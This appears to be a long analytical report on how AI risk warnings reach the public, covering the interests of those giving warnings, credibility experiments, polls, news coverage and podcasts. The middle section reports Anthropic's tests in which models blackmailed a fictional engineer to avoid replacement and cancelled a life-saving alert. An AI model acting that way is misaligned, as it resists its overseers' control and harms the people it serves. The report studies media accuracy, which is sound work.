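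Former employees may also benefit from giving warnings. Kantrowitz mentions podcasts, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, though he adds that this doesn't invalidate what they say. Lambert says people inside the leading companies, Anthropic above all, work with "a religious energy" and lose touch with how others see the technology. People who worry about AI are also more likely to apply to a company known for such concerns, as Coxon did. So even if Hubinger reports his colleagues' beliefs honestly, those beliefs may be a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think.

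### The sceptics' interests

The people who dismiss the warnings also have interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he has set up a super PAC devoted to AI, which is a fund for spending on elections. He blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, blamed the language of "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Michael's department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere. Lambert supports open models, which anyone can download and modify, and admits he feels exposed because a public panic could lead to restrictions on them.

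If having an interest were enough to discredit a warning, these interests would discredit the reassurances too, leaving listeners with hardly anyone to consult. Marcus has less money at stake than Sacks, but he has criticised AI companies for years and has a reputation to protect. Interests are more useful for identifying statements that deserve extra weight, namely those that go against the speaker's apparent interest. Sacks, a persistent critic of Anthropic, made such a statement when he said of Mythos that people should "take this seriously", as did the criminal who argued for stronger courts. Coxon did too when he admitted that he hadn't seen Anthropic cut corners.

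### If they believe it, why do they build it?

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport takes Hubinger and Marks at their word, which makes him angrier. As he sees it, employees of an American company have announced that they are building a weapon of mass destruction, probably can't prevent it from going off by accident, and don't intend to stop building it. He doubts they are right about superintelligence and thinks their warnings really concern a narrow class of system, AI agents with hacking tools, few safety checks and permission to run for days unsupervised. He argues that companies could stop building those and lose almost no revenue. He guesses that they continue because their leaders believe in a superintelligence that will either save the world or destroy it.

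Newport's moral point doesn't depend on his technical one. If a factory owner says there is a 10% chance that his plant will poison the town, the town has a reason to close it, and his frankness doesn't excuse him. The employees' answer, in Marks's words, is commercial pressure and a race with "less responsible" developers. This explains why one company might not stop alone, but it is also an argument for outside rules, which is roughly what Coxon wanted.

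Newport is wrong to say that staff have no interest in stopping, since Marks wrote that many "desperately want to slow down". Newport's claim about revenue is also doubtful, because companies now sell agents that work unsupervised for hours, and these are not clearly different from the kind he wants to ban. Still, his objection and the marketing accusation can't both be right about the same person, because if Hubinger is exaggerating to sell software, he isn't confessing to recklessness.

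Other critics worry about the effect on customers. Fast Company complains that AI executives seem to remind people at every launch how the product might ruin their lives, and asks readers to imagine Steve Jobs introducing the iPhone by dwelling on its possible harm to attention spans. It cites a March 2026 NBC poll in which 57% said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, and recommends talking more about cancer detection and drug discovery. Altman partly agrees. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he told Bloomberg Television that the industry had done "a terrible job" of explaining the benefits.

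This is sensible advice for selling a product, but a company that followed it would leave the public less informed about what its own researchers fear. The advice may not work either. Axios argues that almost every version of the companies' pitch sounds suspicious. People who use a chatbot to tidy up their emails don't believe it will transform their lives, and if a company tells them its next system will be enormously powerful and dangerous, they wonder why it is in such a hurry to build it.

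### Experiments on speakers

In the experiment closest to this subject, the source of the message hardly mattered. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a short text about AI's effect on the environment, either favourable (AI saves energy in buildings) or unfavourable (AI uses as much energy as whole countries). Some saw the text as a scientist's work and others as a news report, while a control group saw no text. People then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The favourable text raised ratings by about 20 points whichever source it came from. The unfavourable text lowered them by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from the news. The source had a detectable effect on only one outcome, whether people wanted a fridge with AI in it, and with so many comparisons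 that result could easily be chance.

A scientist and a journalist are both fairly ordinary sources, and neither would profit from the text, so the experiment provides little evidence about speakers with an obvious stake. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a different experiment with a wider contrast between sources. More than 1,500 Americans read arguments for public policies, labelled as written by either an AI or a human expert. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the label made no difference even though most people believed it.

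Researchers often fear that they will lose credibility if they recommend policies as well as report findings. According to The Conversation, in 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 Americans a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Some of the posts discussed policy options, urged people to act or recommended a particular measure. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that readers trusted Wilson less only when he called for new nuclear power plants. This is encouraging for AI researchers, but one post from an unknown scientist is a weak test, and a call to ban superintelligence may be more like the nuclear recommendation than the other posts.

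Agreement among scientists may matter more than any individual scientist. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus raised their support for beneficial uses of AI. Experts have no such consensus on extinction risk, and in the AI Impacts test, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of that risk.

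Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares insiders and outsiders on AI risk. Researchers could easily run one by showing people the same warning from a current employee with shares, a former employee who gave up her shares, and a university professor, then asking separately how sincere the speaker was and how likely the danger is. Judging by the studies above, the choice of speaker might affect how sincere the warning seems much more than how likely people think the danger is.

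Outside the laboratory, one of a speaker's main effects is on whether people read the message at all. Experiments also miss this effect, because they pay people to read the message whoever wrote it. A professor who held Coxon's opinions but had not resigned would not have appeared on Fox News and CNN the following evening.

### Whom the public trusts

In a survey that Anthropic commissioned, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. YouGov polled 51,993 people for the survey in November and December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. By contrast, 76% of Americans in a Pew survey from late 2024 had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. Researchers at AI companies belong to both groups, and neither poll shows which group the public puts them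 in.

Distrust of companies doesn't necessarily make people dismiss a warning from inside one. They may discount what the company says, but they may also expect it to handle a real danger badly. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, less than two weeks after Coxon's post, found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in the same poll, 69% had followed the news that the companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad.

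Most people in that poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. But in the AP-NORC survey of late September, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support slowing AI down, while people who trusted government more were more likely to support it.

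How much opinion splits by party depends on the question. CBS News found in mid-September that views on AI did not closely follow party lines, and Anthropic's survey also found broad agreement. Yet in the AP-NORC survey, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too fast. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats gave more weight to the environment.

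The politicians who took up Coxon's warning were less evenly divided by party than the public. By a count in The Daily Wire, 22 governors and members of Congress responded to the post with calls to regulate AI, and only three were Republicans. Lichtenberg called the response bipartisan, and it did include Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China but called the risk "scary as hell". If conservatives mostly hear the warning from Democrats such as Senator Chris Murphy, who accused the companies of racing to build a "death machine", they may come to treat it as a Democratic cause. Company heads are unlikely to help, since in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) liberals found their warnings fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Cruz might do better, for the same reason that the criminal did better when he argued for stronger courts.

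## How the news reports AI risk

Journalists usually have to shorten a warning about AI before the public hears it, no matter who gives it. A research finding goes through more steps. Scientists write a paper and a summary, a press office issues a release or a researcher posts online, a reporter writes an article, and an editor adds a headline, which is all that some readers will see. Each person has less space than the one before, and the conditions attached to a finding are the easiest thing to cut.

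### Where exaggeration starts

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggeration. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They collected 462 press releases on health-related research that Britain's 20 leading research universities issued in 2011, and compared each one with its journal article and any news stories about it, 668 in all. They looked for advice to readers that went further than the article's, causal claims based only on correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals or cells. On their scale for causal claims, "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is stronger than "linked to cancer risk" and weaker than "increases cancer risk".

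| Exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it when the release did | News stories containing it when the release did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

By these rates, about 105 of the 261 news stories on correlational research overstated causation, and about 75 of those followed a press release that had already done so. Journalists added some of the exaggeration, but most of it came from university press releases, which scientists normally approve before they go out.

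Exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to get news coverage. Of the releases with inflated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, against 52% of the others, and the gap was also about seven points for the other two kinds of exaggeration. These differences could all be due to chance, but they point the same way, so exaggeration might still modestly increase coverage. Releases that included a caveat about a causal claim were no less likely to get coverage than those without one (69% against 51%), although few releases included any.

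The study is observational. Press offices may exaggerate their duller findings, which would hide some of the benefit of exaggerating, and journalists may have taken some claims directly from the papers. Sumner and colleagues also measured exaggeration against the journal article, so they didn't count any that was already in it.

Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise for AI. The process is shorter there, because an AI company often tests its own model, writes the report without journal review and announces the result itself. The best-known example is a set of tests that Anthropic published in 2025.

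### The blackmail tests, step by step

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In one group of tests, Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It gave the model emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared its values, and more often when they implied that the new system did not share them.

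The system card qualifies this result. The model strongly preferred ethical ways of staying in service, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the testers designed a scenario in which it could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Anthropic found no sign of coherent hidden goals and judged that the concerning behaviour in its tests did not amount to "a major new risk", but said that a more capable model with more powerful tools could increase the risk somewhat.

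The summary of these results left out the 84% figure. It said that the model "sometimes" takes extreme actions such as blackmail when it has no ethical option, and called these actions "rare and difficult to elicit". This is consistent with the 84% rate, which applies only within a scenario that took some effort to build. If one working session in a million put the model in such a scenario, it would resort to blackmail in 84 of every 100 million sessions. Nobody knows the true frequency, and it will depend on how much access companies give their AI systems. Still, a person who read only the summary would have gotten a milder impression than the tests justified.

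By contrast, the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* quotes an X post by Aengus Lynch, who describes himself as a safety researcher at Anthropic, saying that "we see blackmail across all frontier models" whatever goals they have. The quoted words don't mention the fictional company or the lack of other options. As with the British universities, someone close to the research, rather than a reporter, left out the conditions.

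Reporters had about a day to cover a 120-page document. Axios's *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) and Fortune's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) were among the first accounts.

| | Is the scenario fictional? | Did the model have only two options? | How often did it blackmail? | How serious is the risk overall? |
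| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 84% of runs in one version | Not a major new risk |
| BBC | Yes | Yes | "Often" | Not a major new risk |
| Nolan | Yes, and "highly contrived" | Yes | In most runs | Not given |
| Axios | Mentions fictional emails | Not given | "On multiple occasions" | Executives called the model safe |

The articles were fairly accurate. Axios left out the most important condition, but it mentioned that the model first tried less drastic measures. The headlines left out much more, since none of these three mentions a test. The Decoder's headline, *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, presents the threat as a past event, although the article calls the situation simulated. Fox Business's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it*, is similar, but the line below it does call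 the affair "fabricated".

Someone who saw only The Decoder's headline would reasonably believe that an AI had blackmailed a real engineer. The BBC's headline could suggest that a chatbot will turn on anyone who threatens to delete it. Both beliefs would be mistaken. But a reader who later learns that the company and the affair were invented may wrongly dismiss the result. Crash tests are informative even though drivers seldom steer into concrete blocks. We still don't know how often a real AI system will face a similar conflict, and the blackmail test wasn't designed to measure that.

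### How 96% became 96% of models

A month later Anthropic reported similar tests on 16 models from several companies. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life. Anthropic's researchers called that set-up "extremely contrived". They also wrote that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real situations usually offer more options.

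*Anthropic finds* (Çelebi, 2025), an article for the technology site Dataconomy, reports under its headline that 96% of top AI models chose blackmail over shutdown. The 96% was the highest rate for a single model, not the share of models that chose blackmail. A 96% share is also impossible with 16 models, since 15 would be 94% and all 16 would be 100%.

"Up to 96%" is accurate but doesn't show how much the models differed. Nolan describes DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate, while Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* lists 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9% for OpenAI's o3 and 1% for its o4-mini. The last three figures come from adapted versions of the test, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest, but they still matter for judging whether all such models resort to blackmail.

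The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. On this account, the model had learned from stories how cornered machines behave, and the test resembled one of those stories. This makes a secret survival instinct less plausible, but an employee who received the threatening email would have the same problem either way.

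### What pulls coverage towards alarm

The blackmail test, which involved a threat and an affair, gave reporters a more dramatic story than most safety research does. Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI application really bully a human* (2026) argues that the incentive starts with researchers, who need to find evidence of danger to keep their funding and the public's attention. It argues that if they found that advanced models are only large computing systems that people build and manage, the finding would never make the front page of the Wall Street Journal. This argument about motives, made without data, helps to explain why laboratories run such tests and why newspapers print the results, but it doesn't show that any result is wrong, which outsiders can check by repeating the test.

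Alarming coverage also gives companies a reason not to publish test results. Fortune (2025) described people reacting to the Claude tests with words like "scary" and "crazy". Nolan noted in May that Google and OpenAI had drawn criticism for late or missing reports on their own models. Because Anthropic had disclosed more, a reader could easily have thought for a few weeks in 2025 that its model was unusually dangerous. The June tests found comparable behaviour in its rivals' models. The number of frightening stories about a company is therefore a poor guide to how risky its products are.

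Conflict attracts coverage too. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers that found continual power struggles between governments, corporations, experts and citizens. The study also found that all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Readers can learn from a comparison with nuclear weapons how large a harm might be, but not how an AI would cause it.

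News coverage keeps memorable phrases more often than explanations. After Coxon resigned, Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* promised to break down his warning and put his most frightening words in the headline. It opened by saying that the week had left millions of people worried about humanity's future. Hubinger's statement that present models pose little risk is just as short, but it is less suited to a headline.

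### What pulls coverage towards dismissal

Journalists try to be fair by quoting both sides. This becomes false balance when they give two positions equal weight even though the evidence strongly favours one. For example, a broadcaster might pair a climate scientist with a guest who denies that the planet is warming.

Balance is harder to define for AI extinction, because researchers disagree about the risk. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) introduces a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers, which found that the idea of AI escaping human control remains "highly contested" and that many of the claims about it are bold but unsubstantiated. A reporter can still avoid false balance by separating what is in dispute from what isn't. Nobody disputes that Claude Opus 4 produced blackmail threats in the test, so a guest who calls the result invented doesn't deserve half the airtime. People do dispute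 what the result implies about later systems, but a debate on that question between someone certain of doom and someone who sees no danger leaves out most researchers, whose median estimate of the risk in 2023 was 5%. Such a debate could alarm viewers as easily as reassure them.

Writers can also avoid taking a position by comparing a report to science fiction. In *System Card*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) recommended Anthropic's report to anyone looking for "enjoyable hard science fiction". He also quoted the test conditions at length, giving his readers a fuller account than most newspapers did. Without those quotations, the joke would have suggested that the tests were only entertainment.

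Reporters can also treat a warning as company drama and ask who gains from it instead of whether it is true. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* does this with Coxon, whom it calls a "27-year-old kid" with a possible ulterior motive. It also objects, more reasonably, that he never explained how an AI could go from hacking one website to destroying humanity. Anyone who gives such a warning should expect that question, but Coxon's failure to answer it doesn't show that no explanation exists. A reporter could have found several in print, including the one in *AI 2027*.

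### What content analyses find

Most news stories about AI are not about risk, and most stories about AI risk are not about extinction, according to analyses of large numbers of articles. Nearly all of those articles are from before September 2026, a month that may have left people with the impression that the news is full of AI doom. Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found that AI featured in about 10% of stories from January 2025 to June 2026, and climate change in about 2%.

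*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted news coverage from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa by type of risk. Socioeconomic and environmental harms got the most coverage, while harms from how people interact with AI, such as overreliance, got less. The share of coverage given to each type of risk varied by country, except for privacy and security. Left- and right-leaning American outlets emphasised different risks and described them in politicised language, which may help explain why liberals and conservatives increasingly differ in how much they worry about AI.

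A separate analysis of 27 countries ranked existential risk fifth out of six types, just ahead of environmental risk. Such rankings depend heavily on the categories. Allaham and colleagues found environmental harm near the top, but they counted it together with jobs and inequality.

Tone also varies with who is speaking. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that coverage in three leading American dailies was mostly cautious and focused more on everyday uses than on speculative futures. Articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. A 2018 British study found that nearly 60% of articles on AI were tied to the industry's products or announcements, and that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

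Even coverage that mentions risks explains little about them. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos, and Reddit posts about the use of language models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024. The tone was generally positive and became more positive over time. Discussion of risk was mostly about wrong information, with little explanation that models produce it because they generate new text instead of looking up answers. Risks received less attention on TikTok and Reddit than in professional outlets.

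These studies count items, so a paragraph on page 12 counts as much as a front-page story. Ten articles about extinction in one week could frighten more people than a thousand about office software. Still, the counts make it unlikely that a steady stream of doom stories caused the public's wariness of AI, most of which predates the warnings of September 2026.

### How much the framing of an article matters

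In a May 2024 experiment, researchers gave American adults a short definition of AI, then randomly assigned them to read nothing more, a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits, or a 405-word one on its risks. Both articles covered much the same topics, including health care, jobs, policing and schools. The analysis included about 3,000 people, who answered on seven-point scales.

The article on risks lowered people's view of AI's effects on areas such as jobs and health care by 0.80 points, twice as much as the article on benefits raised it (0.40). It also lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, while the article on benefits raised it by 0.24. Reading about risks slightly increased support for federal regulation (0.21), but reading about benefits did not reduce it. Readers of the risk article also lost some confidence that science solves more problems than it creates (0.22),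 which researchers who publicise a danger may not expect.

The measured effects are probably somewhat too large. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this rule to the comparison group, which had no article to read, so the groups weren't quite alike. Readers also answered immediately, after seeing only one side. Outside an experiment, someone who reads that AI threatens jobs may hear the next day that it finds tumours.

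Length and detail seem to matter. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people read a single sentence instead. Support for developing AI was 59% among those who read that it could improve lives, 55% among those who read that it could "spell the end of humanity", and 58% among those who read no sentence. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. The text of an AI story probably does more to shape opinion than a picture of the Terminator, though journalists are right to be tired of using one.

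### Three treatments of the September 2026 warnings

Coxon's post left news organisations with a claim that few of their staff could check. Some tried to explain how it could come true. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026), a report for the American public radio network NPR a week after the resignation, was organised around whether AI could wipe out humanity and, if so, how. This approach answers The Daily Wire's objection and gives listeners separate steps to accept or reject. But a clear account of a mechanism can make an outcome seem more likely than it is, as it did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters in Istanbul, so the account also needs to indicate how probable each step is.

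The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an editorial that Bloomberg published within weeks of the resignation, argues that extinction scenarios are "far from an expert consensus". It attributes the summer's incidents to poor oversight and engineering flaws, which it says companies can fix with known security practices. It recommends confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities, clear legal liability, more testing and better defences for critical infrastructure. Unlike Coxon's post, the editorial shows readers that governments can do something.

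The editorial's reasoning is weaker than its advice. Without a consensus that extinction is likely, experts can still put its chance at 5%. The editorial also cites "numerous technical analyses" that find extinction all but implausible, but names none of them. Blaming the incidents on engineering flaws doesn't answer Marius Hobbhahn's question about what to expect from much more powerful models.

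Brooke Gladstone and Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker discussed two competing narratives, one that maximises AI's power and one that minimises it, in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, broadcast on WNYC's public radio programme *On the Media* on 18 September. They talked for about 20 minutes about how each narrative could lead people to misunderstand the technology and what to do about it. The discussion is useful to listeners who have already heard the warnings and the mockery, but it may confuse those who have heard neither. There is also some danger of false balance in treating the two narratives as equally mistaken before anyone has checked the claims.

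No experiment seems to have compared these treatments. For a listener who wants to understand the warning, I expect an explanation of the mechanism to help most. The editorial's list of measures is closer to what research on fear and efficacy recommends for prompting action.

### Practices with some evidence behind them

The best-supported practice is for researchers to put the conditions in the press release and in their own posts. In the British study, news stories were more likely to carry a caveat when the release had one, and caveats didn't seem to reduce coverage. According to the Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media’s exaggerated reporting of health findings*, the physician and writer Ben Goldacre wants journals to go further by treating a press release as part of the scientific publication, with references, and printing criticism of it as they would of the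 paper. AI companies seldom publish in journals, but they could link each claim in an announcement to the page of the report that supports it.

A headline can make clear that an incident happened in a test without running long, though headline writers often cite lack of space. "AI model blackmails fictional engineer in safety test" is eight words, six fewer than Fortune's headline in May 2025, and it would have prevented the worst misunderstanding, that the model had blackmailed a real person.

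A short definition of AI can also help. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) asked people to define AI before and after they read one of several definitions. Some first described it as a sentient, autonomous being. The two most effective definitions made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to think of it as conscious. Someone who has read such a definition is less likely to mistake a blackmail threat for malice. However, in a German experiment with 862 people, articles that described AI in machine-like terms increased readers' trust in it. A reporter who calls a model a pattern detector should therefore add that it can still do harm, or some readers will find the description reassuring.

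Reporters can also make one phone call to someone who doesn't work for the company and ask what a test does not show. Articles tend to be more positive when they quote only developers and vendors, though this is a correlation, and the outsider may be wrong too.

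## Podcasts, videos, books and public talks

Podcast interviews with AI researchers can run for three hours, while a headline warning about AI has about ten words and a radio report has a few minutes. The extra time lets a guest explain what she means by catastrophe, admit which step of the argument she is least sure of, and answer an objection. But listeners have to choose the episode and stay with it, and far more people probably see a clip or a title than hear the whole conversation.

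### What the extra time allows

The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours publishes long expert interviews with full transcripts. In an interview recorded in January 2026, the host Rob Wiblin and his guest discussed why AI gives the most dangerous boost to moderately skilled people who want to make biological weapons, rather than to amateurs. A short news item would probably have said only that AI helps people make such weapons. According to the episode notes, the guest has since gone to work with the British government and was speaking for himself.

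Follow-up questions can also show that a number doesn't mean what it seems to. Liron Shapira, who thinks AI is likely to be catastrophic, argues with guests on his show *Doom Debates*. In autumn 2026 he asked Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI on X, for his P(doom). Narayanan said "probably 0%" and then "maybe 5% on the high end". Over nearly two hours, he revealed that he expects AI to start improving itself within a year and sees a 5% chance that silicon will replace every human body by 2050. He doesn't count that as doom, so someone who saw only his 0% would think he expects little to change.

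Regular listeners also get to know the host, a one-sided familiarity that psychologists call a parasocial relationship. It may make them more patient with a strange idea, because someone they trust is taking it seriously. The same trust can mislead them if the host is a fan of the guest and lets a weak answer pass.

### What gets lost

Shapira's episode opens with 84 seconds of excerpts, a "cold open" meant to stop people from clicking away. In one excerpt, Narayanan says, "All biological creatures might die. It could happen." Much later, he explains why this doesn't worry him.

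Clips like this also circulate on their own. Michaël Trazzi makes videos about AI safety, and in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) he describes trying to publish one TikTok a day. When he ran out of his own footage, he began cutting up other people's interviews, and those clips reached many more people than his original work. He asks how a two-minute quotation compares with a three-hour podcast. A clip can include a conclusion and perhaps one reason for it, but seldom the objection the host raised later in the interview.

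Even people who start a video usually miss most of it. The average viewer of the best-known video about *AI 2027* watched 29% of it, or about ten minutes. Individual viewing times may have varied widely. For example, one in five viewers could have watched to the end while the others left after about four minutes. With an average that low, only a minority would hear a caveat placed near the end.

Almost everyone sees the title and the thumbnail, the small picture that people click. According to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, the channel behind that video makes dozens of thumbnails for each release, most of them after launch. YouTube lets creators test several at once to see which does best. These tests measure how well a thumbnail attracts viewers, but not whether it gives a fair idea of the contents.

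Book titles can also leave out important details. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it reached the New York Times bestseller list. Their claim is about superintelligence built with methods and understanding much like today's. The title mentions neither the kind of AI nor the condition about methods, so someone who only sees the book in a shop could reasonably think it is about chatbots, or that no future method could be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares still consider the danger extreme, and they might reply that a title that included these details would have sold far fewer copies.

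### The main formats and their audiences

In an expert interview, one person who knows a field questions another. Dwarkesh Patel, whose YouTube channel has more than a million subscribers, interviews AI researchers and the heads of AI companies. When *AI 2027* came out, he spoke at length with two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander. Many people in his audience work in technology, and his guests often assume that listeners know the vocabulary.

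In a narrated series, a reporter tells a story over several episodes and explains it along the way. Longview's podcast *The Last Invention*, which began in 2025, uses this format to cover the history of AI and the people who want to stop it, speed it up or prepare for it. The format suits beginners better than an interview, though the reporter decides which objections they hear.

Video makers have found the largest audiences. In July 2025, 80,000 Hours launched the YouTube channel AI in Context with *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a film about *AI 2027*. Aric Floyd presents it from a set with a board game and a globe. His team had hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views and got more than 10 million. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* argues that the scenario deserves attention because of its authors' forecasting records and the war games behind it. These are reasons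 to trust the authors, but they don't show that any step of the story is likely. Critics also complained that the film didn't make clear enough how much of the scenario depends on the authors' judgement.

Rational Animations makes cartoons that explain arguments about AI and the future. Robert Miles, a British video maker, has explained technical ideas about AI safety on camera for about ten years. In *Writing Doom* (2024), a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd, television writers try to work out a plot about superintelligence.

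| Example | Format | Size of audience | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* | Narrated film on YouTube | More than 10 million | Views, most of them partial |
| Rational Animations' film with the campaign group ControlAI | Animated explainer | 1.4 million | Views |
| *Writing Doom* | Short fiction film | About 500,000 | Views |
| *The AI Doc* in American cinemas | Documentary | About 100,000 | Tickets, estimated from takings |
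| Soares's talk at Harvard, March 2026 | Public talk | About 180 | People in the room |

These figures measure different things, since a YouTube view can come from someone who left after a minute, while a person in a lecture hall usually hears the whole talk. The Harvard audience was also small enough that someone could ask its members what they thought.

### The AI Doc

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in March 2026 and is the most prominent documentary on the subject so far. Roher is about to become a father and asks his interviewees whether this is a good time to have a child. *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026), Dartmouth's report on a college screening, describes the range of replies. One interviewee says there has never been a better time, and another calls AI "the last mistake humans will ever get to make".

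The film presents the fears first and the promises second, then argues that both come from the same abilities, since an AI that could cure cancer could also design a weapon. Reality TV World's *Sundance movie review* praises this order and notes that experts suggest five things viewers can do, but also says that the directors cut between soundbites very quickly. More than 30 people appear in 104 minutes, so they have at most about three and a half minutes each on average. Even a long film can therefore contain little long explanation, and viewers may learn that experts disagree but not why.

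Critics disagreed about whether the film should have taken a side. ScreenAnarchy's *The AI Doc* (2026) describes its middle position as frustratingly noncommittal on the surface, but as a reflection of real uncertainty. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* identifies the film's great strength as trying to start a conversation more than to reach conclusions. The Dartmouth panel of four professors and a moderator was harsher. They agreed that the film included diverse voices, but said it amplified the hype and anxiety that help AI companies win investment and contracts, and neglected present harms. One panelist, David Kraemer, objected to the feeling that AI "has just sort of fallen out of the sky" and that nobody can do anything about it.

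None of these reviewers measured what audiences took from the film. In the United States it opened in 786 cinemas and grossed $1,271,825 in two weeks, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). At about $12 a ticket, that is roughly 100,000 people. The opening weekend averaged $822 per cinema, which at the same ticket price is fewer than 70 people over three days.

*The AI Doc* reached Netflix in September 2026, a week after Coxon's resignation. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) says that hundreds of millions of people can now see it, a figure that counts subscribers, not viewers. Although the film doesn't take sides, the center, whose co-founders appear in it, is using it to campaign. It asks readers to share the film with five people and hopes for "massive public pressure" on how companies use AI.

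### What is in 1,259 hours of podcasts

It is hard to say what audiences hear on AI podcasts because there is too much for one person to listen to. In April 2026 a LessWrong user published *What's actually inside 1,259 hours of AI safety podcasts*, about a search tool that splits 392 episodes from shows including Patel's, 80,000 Hours and AXRP into 75,534 searchable moments. The episodes average more than three hours, and listening to them all would take 157 days at eight hours a day.

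According to the post, "deceptive alignment", in which an AI behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal, dominates the conversation. The evidence is a search for the phrase, which returned eight relevant moments in four podcasts, about one in 9,400 of the total. The post gives no counts for other topics, and a search tool that returns the best matches doesn't measure how often people discuss something.

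The tool's maker acknowledges having no background in software or alignment research. The maker's follow-up, *I indexed 1,259 hours of AI safety podcasts*, lists gaps in the collection, which has no episodes of *Doom Debates* or *The Cognitive Revolution* and only three appearances by Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist. Leaving out his other interviews and a show about doom would make the podcasts look calmer than they are. The index is useful for finding where somebody explained an idea, but it doesn't yet show what listeners hear. It could support a content analysis if someone drew episodes at random and weighted them by audience.

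### Whether long formats change minds

Soares's Harvard talk on 11 March 2026, part of a series on science books, is the best-documented test of a live event. Of the roughly 180 people there, 129 answered a survey beforehand and 113 answered one afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 who did both. People chose one of seven ranges for the risk, and the researchers treated each answer as the midpoint of its range.

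The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the talk look more persuasive than it was, since the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median could only jump from one range to the next, so a modest number of people moving above 60% raised it by 20 points. 61% of the audience chose the same range both times, while 29 people chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

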